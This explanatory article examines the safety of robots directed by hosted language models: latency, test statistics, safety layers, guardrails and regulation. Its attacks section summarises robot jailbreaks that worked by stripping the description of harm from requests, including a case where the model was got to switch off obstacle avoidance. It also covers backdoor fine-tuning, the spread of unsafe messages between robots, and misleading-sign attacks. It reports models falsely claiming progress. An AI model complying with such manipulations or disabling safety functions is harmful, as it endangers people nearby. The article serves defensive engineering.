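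凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a 96% success rate but notes that Google didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made. If it made 50 and succeeded in 48, the true rate could be anywhere from about 86% to over 99%. The figure is also for sorting brackets and doesn't show how often a failure could have hurt a worker, which is what matters for safety.

Other uses give the model less direct control. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) released an earlier planner, ER 1.6, with a new ability to read gauges, developed with Boston Dynamics. Automation World's *Boston Dynamics and Google bring Gemini AI to Spot robot* describes the use of ER 1.6 in Orbit, software that inspects facilities from pictures Spot takes. An engineer who trusts a misread pressure gauge might open the wrong valve, even though the misreading itself doesn't move anything.

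### Why a wrong command is worse than a wrong answer

If the complaints assistant refunds $200 instead of $20, the firm can try to get the money back, but Li and colleagues point out that no filter can correct a misapplied surgical tool after the fact. Compensation for an injury is also uncertain. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* asks whether the user, the robot's manufacturer or the company that trained the model would be responsible, and notes that the relevant laws are untested in such cases.

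Nobody can check each command before the robot acts on it. A firm could have an employee read every letter a model writes before it goes out, but a robot that receives one command a second receives 28,800 in an eight-hour shift. A supervisor usually learns what a command was by watching the robot carry it out.

Mistakes also affect what the model has to deal with next. The complaints assistant's reply to one customer has no effect on the next customer's letter. A robot's movement changes what its camera will show. In Li and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, the model picks each action from the instruction *l* and everything observed so far:

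$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid o_1, \dots, o_t,\ l)$$

When a model's output moves a machine, the next observation, *o*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, depends on the action *a<sub>t</sub>*. Even without this feedback, small error rates add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, since 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37. Feedback can make this better or worse. A robot that detects it has drifted left can correct itself, but one that doesn't ends up in situations its makers never trained it for.

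Berman and colleagues saw this happen on a real Go2 when they asked models to find a table marked with a blue X and walk up to it. Some older models missed the table and kept going, reporting that they were getting nearer while they moved away. Judging progress is hard for specialised models too. When Hansen and Xu asked ER 2 to sort video frames into five stages of a task, from just started to nearly done, it chose the right stage 57.4% of the time. A robot that relies on such judgements could start the next step before finishing the last one.

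The robot's surroundings also become part of the model's input. A stranger can influence the complaints assistant only through the text of a letter, but a robot's camera takes in every sign, screen and object in view, and the developer controls few of them. A scene can mislead a model even without an attacker. In one of Berman and colleagues' trials, Grok 4.1 Fast mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table and sent the robot charging at the glass, though the researchers stopped it in time. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a small bin as out of the way because it appeared left of a crosshair on the image. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

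### Refusing a request and judging a command

Chatbot makers train their models to refuse requests for things like bomb-making instructions, which are dangerous whoever asks. Robots receive few such requests. As Huang and colleagues note, "move forward" is safe in an open space and may be catastrophic near a cliff or a person. The danger depends on both the command and the situation, and a filter that reads only the text has no information about the situation.

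George Pappas, a robotics researcher quoted in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), notes that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. A model could refuse every malicious request and still scald someone by misjudging where their hand was. The wording of a command can also matter. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a robot behaved differently when told to "grab" a ball than when told to "pick up" the same ball.

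Current models don't even reliably refuse hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a September 2026 test called RoboHarm, in which researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct2 control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly asked for five hazardous tasks. In 300 trials they recorded 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model on one task. In trials without a refusal, the robot may have tried and failed, but clumsiness is not much of a safeguard when models are improving quickly.

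King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* summarises an older study that tested models in everyday situations, such as helping in a kitchen. Every model approved at least one command that could have caused serious harm.

Google reports better results on its own test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which has hundreds of harmful prompts disguised as normal requests. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5% of them. ER 2, the planner that Google sells for robots, resisted 82%, so nearly one in five got through. 凤凰网 points out that the higher score does not belong to the new robotics model. The test is open source, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), so developers can run it themselves, but an attacker can also run it and keep the prompts that work.

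None of these scores measures whether a model's ordinary commands are safe. Hansen and Xu describe a test that comes closer, because the right command depends on the scene. In that test, ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume when the area was clear. This is the right behaviour, but it relies on the model detecting the person and on the stop command arriving in time.

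### Fifteen metres per API call

Suppose a hosted model steers a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour), and each API call takes 1.5 seconds. The vehicle travels 15 metres between taking a picture and receiving a command based on it. If a child steps into the road 12 metres ahead just after the camera takes the picture, the vehicle will reach the child before the command arrives, and the command will be based on a picture that doesn't show the child.

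The vehicle also needs room to brake. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *b*, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The vehicle travels about 15 metres while waiting for the API. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, adds another 7 metres, so the vehicle stops after 22 metres.

The example assumes that the vehicle keeps a constant speed while it waits, that the 1.5 seconds includes every delay from camera to brakes, and that nothing on board can brake without the model. A separate emergency brake or a lower speed would change the result. A warehouse robot moving at half a metre per second, for example, covers only 75 centimetres in 1.5 seconds.

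The slowest calls matter more than the average one. If one call in 1,000 takes ten seconds, a robot that makes a call every second will face that delay about every 17 minutes, and a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would travel 100 metres during it. If the connection drops, no reply comes. Checking commands also adds delay. In *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026), a second language model reviewed each command before a small robot car carried it out, which raised the total delay from under one second to 8 or 9 seconds. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would travel 80 to 90 metres in that time.

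Google designed ER 2's streaming connection to shorten these delays, and hosted models will probably keep getting faster. But a developer who relies on someone else's servers and a public network can't guarantee how long the next delay will be, even after measuring past ones.

### Ten billion tests

Failure rates that seem low for text are alarmingly high for a machine that acts every second. Suppose a developer tests a controller with 10,000 commands and every one is safe. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. A controller that issues one command a second issues 3,600 an hour, and

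$$3{,}600 \times \frac{3}{10{,}000} \approx 1.1$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the controller might still fail about once an hour. The true rate could be far lower, but the tests don't establish that.

Now suppose the developer wants evidence for at most one failure in a million hours. A million hours contain 3.6 billion commands, so the number of faultless tests needed is

$$n \approx 3 \times 3{,}600 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{10}$$

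or about ten billion. At one test a second, this would take more than 340 years. A thousand copies running side by side could finish in about four months, but at a tenth of a cent per call the bill would be over $10 million, and a single failure would mean that the tests no longer supported the claim.

Like the 3/*n* rule, these figures assume that the tests are independent and realistic and that testers notice every failure. Independence is the least likely to hold. Two camera images taken a second apart on the same street are nearly identical, so 10,000 commands from one drive, which would last less than three hours, provide much less information than 10,000 separate situations. The model must also stay the same throughout, and if the provider silently changes it, the count starts again from zero. The figures also don't cover an attacker, who picks situations the tests left out.

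Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered aircraft software required to fail less than once in ten million hours, and sometimes less than once in a billion. They concluded that nobody could test such software for long enough to show that it met the requirement. Running several separately written versions and taking a vote didn't solve the problem. Calculating the combined failure rate would mean assuming that the versions fail independently, and experiments had shown that different programmers' versions often fail on the same inputs.

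In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini gave a simple way to think about a clean record in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, and the tester started with no particular opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

$$\Pr(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

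The system therefore has an even chance of running without a failure for as long as it already has. The controller's 10,000 tests amount to 2.8 hours of operation, so it has about a 26% chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without a failure. To have a 99% chance, it would first need to run for nearly 800 hours without one.

A tester can start with a lower estimate of the failure rate if there are good reasons for it, and much of the argument about aircraft software is over which reasons are good enough. Engineers can read that software's source code, restrict what the program does, and sometimes prove parts of it correct. A developer using a hosted model can do none of this to the model.

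Simulation and large fleets can produce far more test hours than Butler and Finelli could have expected, and they help a great deal with common failures. But a simulator contains only the hazards somebody thought to include, and testing a fleet for millions of hours on public roads exposes the public to the failures the test is meant to count.

Many robots don't need a failure rate as low as one in a million hours. If a machine is too light and slow to hurt anyone, a failure every hour or so might only be annoying, and 10,000 tests without a failure could be enough. The number of tests needed depends on the worst harm the machine could do, so a developer should work that out first.

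### Attacks on robots

Robey and colleagues' experiments are from 2024, and the models they attacked are now several generations old. They asked each of three systems to perform seven harmful actions, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each request five times. They first asked openly, then with fewer details about the situation. They also used RoboPAIR, an automated attack they developed.

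| System | Tested on | Open request | Asked again with fewer details | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a driving model from NVIDIA | Video clips | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot directed by GPT-4o | Real robot | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2 | Real robot | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

Leaving the description of harm out of a request takes no skill, and it worked in 101 of 105 attempts. The models had been refusing because of that description, and without it the request was an ordinary command. Dolphins had no vehicle to control, so an attempt counted as a success if the model wrote a dangerous driving plan. The Go2 robot physically performed the actions. The researchers also got its model to switch off obstacle avoidance, after which the robot would walk into whatever was in front of it. A safety function that the model can switch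 off gives no protection against a manipulated model.

In April 2026, Xie and Wei-Kocsis fine-tuned four open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, to turn a robot left whenever the user's instruction contained a certain ordinary phrase. They ran the models on their own computer and tested them in simulation and on a small real robot car. This backdoor worked 83% of the time on average, but only when the poisoned training examples contained the exact command format the robot used. When the researchers poisoned just the model's intermediate plain-language step, the robot usually did what the user had asked. Having a second model check each command cut the success rate to 20% but caused the long delay described above.

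The researchers call this attack stealthy because the models still handled more than 93% of normal commands correctly. That seems generous, since the untampered system scored nearly 100%. If 7% of normal commands failed, a developer who tried 50 would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure. The poisoned examples also made up three-eighths of the fine-tuning data, far more than an outsider could plant on the web. The attack is more realistic for someone who publishes a ready-made robot model and hopes that others will download it or that a host will rent it out.

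A month later, *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined teams of robots that coordinate by sending each other messages in plain language. The attacker could talk to only one robot. In simulated warehouse, hospital and convoy scenes, the researchers counted 832 unsafe events, and 512 of them (61.5%) followed messages that robots had forwarded to one another. About one in ten had passed through at least five steps. The team included GPT-5.1, which got a perfect security score when the researchers tested a robot on its own with standard harmful prompts. Unsafe behaviour still spread in the group, which suggests that a robot may accept an instruction from a teammate that it would refuse from an outsider.

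All of these results come from simulation, so the count of unsafe events doesn't show how a real team would fare with radio failures and human supervisors. The measure of stealth is also weak. It is the robots' share of all messages, so an attack automatically counts as stealthier when the robots send more messages. The main finding is that testing each robot separately would have missed most of the unsafe events, and it doesn't depend on the stealth measure.

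Attackers can also use the robot's surroundings, by placing something where its camera will pass. This requires no account, password or network connection. *CHAI* (Burbano and colleagues, 2025) showed misleading signs to vision-language models that were directing cars and drones, and the models followed the signs instead of their original instructions. Most of the tests used recorded or simulated scenes, but one used a real robotic vehicle. *TrojanRobot* (2024), which Xie and Wei-Kocsis cite, combined this approach with a backdoor, so that a particular visual cue triggered the planted behaviour.

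None of these studies traces a real-world injury to such an attack. The researchers experimented on robots and simulators they controlled and didn't search accident records, so the studies can't rule out such an injury. An investigator could also easily miss an attack. If a robot hit somebody after an ordinary-sounding instruction, the only sign of an attack might be in the text and images the robot had sent to the model, which its owner may not have kept.

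## How can a machine be made safe without trusting the model that directs it?

A developer can protect a machine from many of its model's mistakes by adding an independent safety layer. This is a small, separately verified component on the machine that checks each command from the model and can block or replace it. It protects only against hazards that the designers specified and the sensors can detect. Within those limits, it works with any model, including one that somebody has tampered with or that the provider has replaced.

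### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

The classic version of this design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *S3A* (2012) lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics among its early uses. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine. A simple backup controller does one thing reliably, such as braking, and a decision module chooses between the two controllers.

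*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind on F-16 fighter jets, where the complex controller is the pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

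With a hosted model as the complex controller, the process goes like this:

1. The model sends a command, such as "move forward at 2 metres per second".
2. The decision module calculates where the machine would be a fraction of a second later, and how fast it would be moving.
3. It checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If so, the machine carries out the command. If not, the backup controller takes over.
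5. The model regains control once the danger has passed or, in stricter designs, once a person has reset the machine.

Every command that passes the check leaves the machine in a state the backup can recover from. The check has to look ahead because a machine that hasn't broken any rule yet may already be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to switch to the backup early enough. The designer works out which states the backup can recover from, then shrinks that set by the furthest the machine could move towards danger in one time step. The backup takes over as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set.

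A verified safety layer suits hosted models particularly well because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the complex controller changes. A proof about the brakes still holds after the provider swaps the model, even though the old model's record of faultless tests loses its value. Hobbs and colleagues add that the safety layer should increase confidence in a machine, not replace all confidence in its main controller.

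The switching rule is the hardest part to design, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). The backup and the decision module must run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the protection is lost if an operating system crash stops either of them. This is a good reason to put both on a separate processor, as some Simplex designs do.

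The backup doesn't always have to be simple. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the backup's proposals while the machine runs instead of verifying the backup in advance. The backup keeps proposing escape routes, and the machine stores the last one that passed the check. If a new proposal fails, the machine follows the stored route. They used this design to prevent collisions in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands.

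### Braking in time

A control barrier function is a formula that measures how much safety margin a machine has left. Suppose a warehouse robot is *d* metres from a shelf, moving towards it at speed *v*, and can brake at *b* metres per second squared. Its margin is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

If *h* is negative, the robot can no longer stop in time. For *h* to be a control barrier function, the robot must always have some acceleration *a* available, in every safe state, that satisfies

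$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which the margin changes and *γ* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small. At zero it may not shrink at all, so it never becomes negative.

For this robot, *ḣ* = −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*), so the rule becomes a limit on acceleration:

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

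Full braking, *a* = −*b*, always satisfies it. The table is for a robot moving at 2 metres per second, with *b* = 2 and *γ* = 1.

| Distance to shelf | Margin *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² (may speed up) |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 (may hold its speed) |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² (must brake gently) |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (must brake fully) |

If the model commands an acceleration above the limit, the safety layer substitutes the closest one that the rule permits. A Simplex switch would leave the model's command unchanged until the last moment and then brake fully. Hobbs and colleagues note that such switching can wear out motors and feel abrupt, while the gradual method needs more computation. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) say in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that filters can also make a machine flick back and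 forth between commands. Their Simplex design for mobile robots stayed safe when they injected faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

The check must run on the robot. If detecting the shelf and applying the brakes takes a tenth of a second, the robot needs an extra 20 centimetres to stop. If it had to wait 1.5 seconds for a braking decision from an API, it would need an extra 3 metres.

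The answer is accurate only if the numbers in the formula are. On a wet floor, the brakes might slow the robot at 1 metre per second squared instead of 2. A robot that began braking 1 metre from the shelf would hit it at about 1.4 metres per second, even though the software had worked as designed. Designers therefore use the weakest braking they expect and add a buffer.

### Cheaper protections

Several other measures are easier to build and don't require the machine to predict its own movement.

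| Measure | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of permitted commands | Actions the developer never meant to allow | A permitted command at the wrong moment |
| Fixed limits on speed and force | Violent movements | Slow harm, such as blocking an exit |
| An emergency stop on the machine | Any movement, once a person or sensor triggers it | Harm before the trigger, or caused by stopping |
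| An expiry time on every command, with a safe default | Action on outdated commands, or after the connection fails | A wrong command that arrives on time |
| Human approval | Irreversible acts that the reviewer recognises as wrong | Mistakes that the reviewer overlooks |

The list of commands should leave out any command that weakens another protection, such as the Go2's option to switch off obstacle avoidance. Limits on speed and force belong in the motor controller, since the model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Speed limits are especially effective because the energy of a collision rises with the square of speed. A 100-kilogram robot has 200 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second and 12.5 joules at half a metre per second.

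The expiry time should run from the moment the camera took the picture. If commands expire after one second, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second starts braking after 10 metres, however long the API takes.

People can't approve every command, so it makes sense to save approval for rare and irreversible acts such as opening a chemical valve. The reviewer should see the command itself and the sensor readings, because the model's explanation could be wrong in the same way as its command, or more persuasive than the evidence justifies.

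Operators may disable a protection that intervenes too often. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch off the F-16 system. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

### Guardrails that judge the plan

A braking rule can't tell that a robot is about to park in front of a fire exit. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built RoboGuard to catch plans that are dangerous because of where the robot is and what surrounds it. The designer writes general rules in English, such as "do not harm others". A second language model, which never sees the user's request, reads the rules along with the robot's current map and turns them into formal logic. For example,

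$$G(\lnot\,\mathrm{goto}(\text{region 1}))$$

means that the robot must never go to region 1. Ordinary software then compares the planned actions with the formulas and rejects a plan that breaks one. Hiding the user's request from the second model means that an attacker can't easily talk it into writing bad rules.

The researchers tested RoboGuard by attacking a robot planner with RoboPAIR, the automated attack that had defeated earlier robots. RoboGuard reduced the share of attacks that produced an unsafe plan from 92.3% to 2.3%. An attacker who could read RoboGuard's rules and map succeeded 5.2% of the time. The robot still completed all of its safe tasks, though these were easy, such as inspecting a plant. On a real robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 attacks, but with so few trials the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%.

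Later tests of RoboGuard by other groups were much less favourable. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 unsafe commands and 83 safe ones. RoboGuard accepted 39% of the unsafe commands and only 75% of the safe ones. The paper's own system, SafeGate, accepted none of the unsafe commands and 93% of the safe ones.

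SafeGate uses a language model to list possible hazards, then applies fixed rules to accept the command, reject it or ask a person. It also checks conditions while the robot works. If one fails, the robot halts, and the planner can't restart it. SafeGate asked for help with only 28% of the commands that the researchers had labelled ambiguous, so it probably decides too often without asking.

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails on instructions that mostly mix harmless requests with a dangerous one. The correct response is to refuse the dangerous part and do the rest. RoboGuard let the attack through in 9% of 97 cases and handled only 16% correctly. The paper's own system, RuleGraph, let none through and handled 84% correctly. RuleGraph splits the instruction into parts, judges each in the context of the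 whole, and has a model check the plan against every relevant safety rule without seeing the planner's justification.

In these tests, harmful plans got past RoboGuard only because its language model had written a wrong or incomplete rule. Given a request to leave an oven on with its door open, the model wrote a rule against switching the oven *off*, which the software then enforced correctly. Formal logic proves only that a plan follows the rules, so it can't correct a bad rule.

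SafeGate and RuleGraph, like RoboGuard, did best in tests that their own inventors designed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing guardrails on the same simulated household robot. It used 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones disguised with five kinds of attack. The table shows four of the guardrails. The two classifiers are the versions that read the robot's plan as text.

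| Guardrail | Attacks that caused the harm | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | – | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (classifier) | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard (classifier) | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe (a language model checks each action) | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe hardly distinguished attacks from safe instructions. It intervened on 93% of the attacks, which makes it look the safest, but also on 91% of the safe instructions. RoboGuard allowed harm in 23.9% of attacks, about ten times the rate in its inventors' tests, although those tests used different tasks and counted harm differently.

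Showing the classifiers the robot's camera image made them miss more attacks. EMBGuard, for example, missed 38% of attacks when given only the plan and 66% when also given the image. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary household scenery made dangerous instructions look harmless.

RoboGuard's checks took an average of 7.6 seconds per task, and RoboSafe's took 22.8 seconds. Such guardrails can review a plan before the robot starts, but they are far too slow to stop it from hitting somebody.

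These experiments mostly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models probably write better rules. Even so, nobody can verify a language model the way engineers verify a braking circuit. A guardrail built on a language model is a useful extra filter, but the machine still needs a safety layer that works when that filter fails.

### What gets past the safety layer

A rule-based check catches the hazards its engineer thought of and is "structurally blind to everything else", as Obi and colleagues put it. If nobody told a warehouse robot that two cleaning chemicals react with each other, it will store them side by side. The safety layer will not intervene, because each movement is slow, precise and far from any person.

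A permitted action can also be wrong because of something the robot doesn't know. Obi and colleagues give the example of fetching a bottle from the fridge for someone in the bedroom. Whether that is safe depends on what is in the bottle and who is in the bedroom. In their simulations, RoboGuard accepted all ten tasks where the danger came from missing information.

Even a correct safety rule fails when its sensor data is wrong. RoboGuard needs an accurate map, and a braking rule needs an accurate distance measurement. A scanner that sweeps one horizontal plane near the floor will miss a load sticking out from a shelf above that plane. Designers can make the machine stop when a sensor stops sending data or gives impossible readings, but a wrong reading that looks plausible is harder to catch.

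A language model used to check another may share its faults. In RoboGuard's tests, GPT-4o was both the planner and the trusted checker. Hiding the user's request from the checker prevents the request from manipulating it, but doesn't correct faults the two share. If GPT-4o fails to identify a hammer as a possible weapon, the planner and the checker will both miss the danger.

Stopping is also not always safe. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup has to be something like circling at a safe height. A legged robot may collapse if an emergency stop cuts its power, and a surgical robot may have to withdraw an instrument before it can stop. For such machines, the backup is a complicated controller that engineers have to verify. Several dangers may also require different responses. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent one first, so an aircraft might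 enter forbidden airspace to avoid hitting the ground.

### Does it help to ask several providers?

Suppose two models each approve a dangerous command 1% of the time, and the machine acts only if both approve. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 dangerous commands. In general, if each is wrong with probability *p* and their mistakes have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is

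$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 0.31%, or about one in 330, so the second model cuts the failure rate to a third instead of a hundredth.

The 0.3 is invented, but there are good reasons to expect some correlation. Model makers train on much of the same public text, a misleading sign can fool any model that reads it, and attacks developed on one model often work on others. Even conventional programs written by different programmers often share faults. A developer could measure the correlation by counting how often both models fail on the same test scenes, but if failures are rare, this takes too many tests to be practical.

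A second provider helps most with problems that affect only one company, such as a dishonest router, a bad update or an outage. The second provider has to run a different model, since the same model would repeat the same mistakes. The machine must also wait for the slower answer, and it needs a safe default for when the models disagree. It is sensible to require two models to agree before an irreversible act and to ask a person when they don't, but a vote between models should not be the only protection against injury.

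### What the rules require

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and, under the text as corrected in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks before selling it. Connecting the machine to a remote device must not create a hazardous situation, which is relevant to a robot that takes orders through an API. A machine whose behaviour evolves by itself must stay within its defined task and area of movement. If a machine relies on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, an outside body has to assess it, so keeping learned models out of the safety layer is simpler legally as well as technically.

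IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, meaning safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It defines four safety integrity levels for safety functions, such as "stop when a person is near". At level 2, a safety function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once per million hours, and at level 3 less than once per ten million. Testing can't realistically show that a model issuing a command every second meets even the level 2 limit. If the scanner, safety processor and brakes perform the safety function without the model, the model doesn't need a safety level, but the developer must show that the model can't interfere with them.

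ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their workplaces. Its methods for letting people work near robots include making the robot slow or stop as someone approaches and limiting the force of any contact. Driverless warehouse trucks have a separate standard, ISO 3691-4. Standards are usually voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows one that the EU has formally recognised, its machine is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

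The main guidance on AI for power stations, waterworks and similar sites is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published on 3 December 2025 with partners including Australian, British, Canadian and German agencies. This non-binding guidance says that language models are typically used in an operator's business networks, perhaps on data exported from the control system, while smaller predictive models work closer to the equipment. It advises operators to build in oversight and failsafes, and warns that staff who rely on AI may overlook problems that the AI misses and lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

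The company that puts a machine on the market is responsible for its safety, whatever parts it bought and however little its model supplier discloses. A developer who connects a hosted model to someone else's robot can legally become its manufacturer if the change creates a hazard that the original maker didn't foresee and that requires new protective measures.

The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The supplier of a defective model may therefore share liability for an injury. If a company refuses to hand over evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume its product was defective. An injured person may still find it much easier to sue the robot's maker than to prove a fault in a model that only its supplier can examine.

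Developers should write a safety case that would still hold if the model's commands were random or hostile. They should also log the text and images the robot sent, the commands it received and every intervention by the safety layer, so that investigators can trace the cause of an accident.

### A warehouse robot

Suppose a firm wants a hosted model to direct a wheeled robot that carries bins between shelves and packing stations. The robot can travel at 2 metres per second and brake at 2 metres per second squared.

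The model directing the warehouse robot receives the list of orders and a map. It can return only five commands: go to a station, pick up a bin, set one down, wait or ask for help. A program on the robot rejects a command if it is more than five seconds old, names an unknown station or would leave the robot or a bin in front of an exit. A person has to approve any move into the area where staff repair shelves. Conventional navigation software chooses the route and steers the robot.

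A safety controller on its own processor reads a laser scanner and controls the brakes. The model has no command that can change its settings. It has to allow for people walking towards the robot, and engineers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the controller takes *τ* seconds to react, the clear distance it needs is

$$S = 1.6\left(\tau + \frac{v}{b}\right) + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

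The first term is how far the person walks before the robot stops, and the other two add up to how far the robot travels. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the robot needs 3 metres at full speed, 1.3 metres at 1 metre per second and 0.7 metres at half a metre per second. If the scanner can detect a person only 1.3 metres away at a blind corner, the controller limits the robot to 1 metre per second there. A real design would add extra distance to allow for measurement errors.

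If the API stops responding, the robot finishes its current move, drives to a marked parking bay and waits. It can do this safely because neither navigation nor braking depends on the API. If the scanner fails, the robot brakes at once because it can no longer detect whether the way to the bay is clear.

Suppose an attacker takes over the model and orders the robot to a station while somebody is standing in the way. The robot stops before it reaches the person. If the attacker orders it to leave a bin in front of the fire exit, the program rejects the command. The attacker can still cost the firm money by sending the robot back and forth all night or mixing up customers' orders. The attacker could also have the robot store reactive chemicals together, unless somebody has added a rule about which bins may share a shelf.

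The firm doesn't have to trust the model, the provider or the router to prevent collisions, but it still has to trust the following.

| What the firm still trusts | Why it is reasonable | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The laser scanner | The maker has certified it for detecting people, and it reports its own faults | Overhanging loads above the plane it scans |
| The safety controller | Its program is short enough for engineers to verify, and it runs separately | A wrong setting, such as too short a stopping distance |
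| The brakes and floor | Staff test stopping distances regularly with a full load | A spill, worn tyres or an overloaded bin |
| The map and command rules | People wrote them, and ordinary software enforces them | A new exit or chemical that nobody added |
| The staff who approve moves and maintain the robot | They have training and few requests to review | Routine approval, or a disabled scanner after too many false stops |
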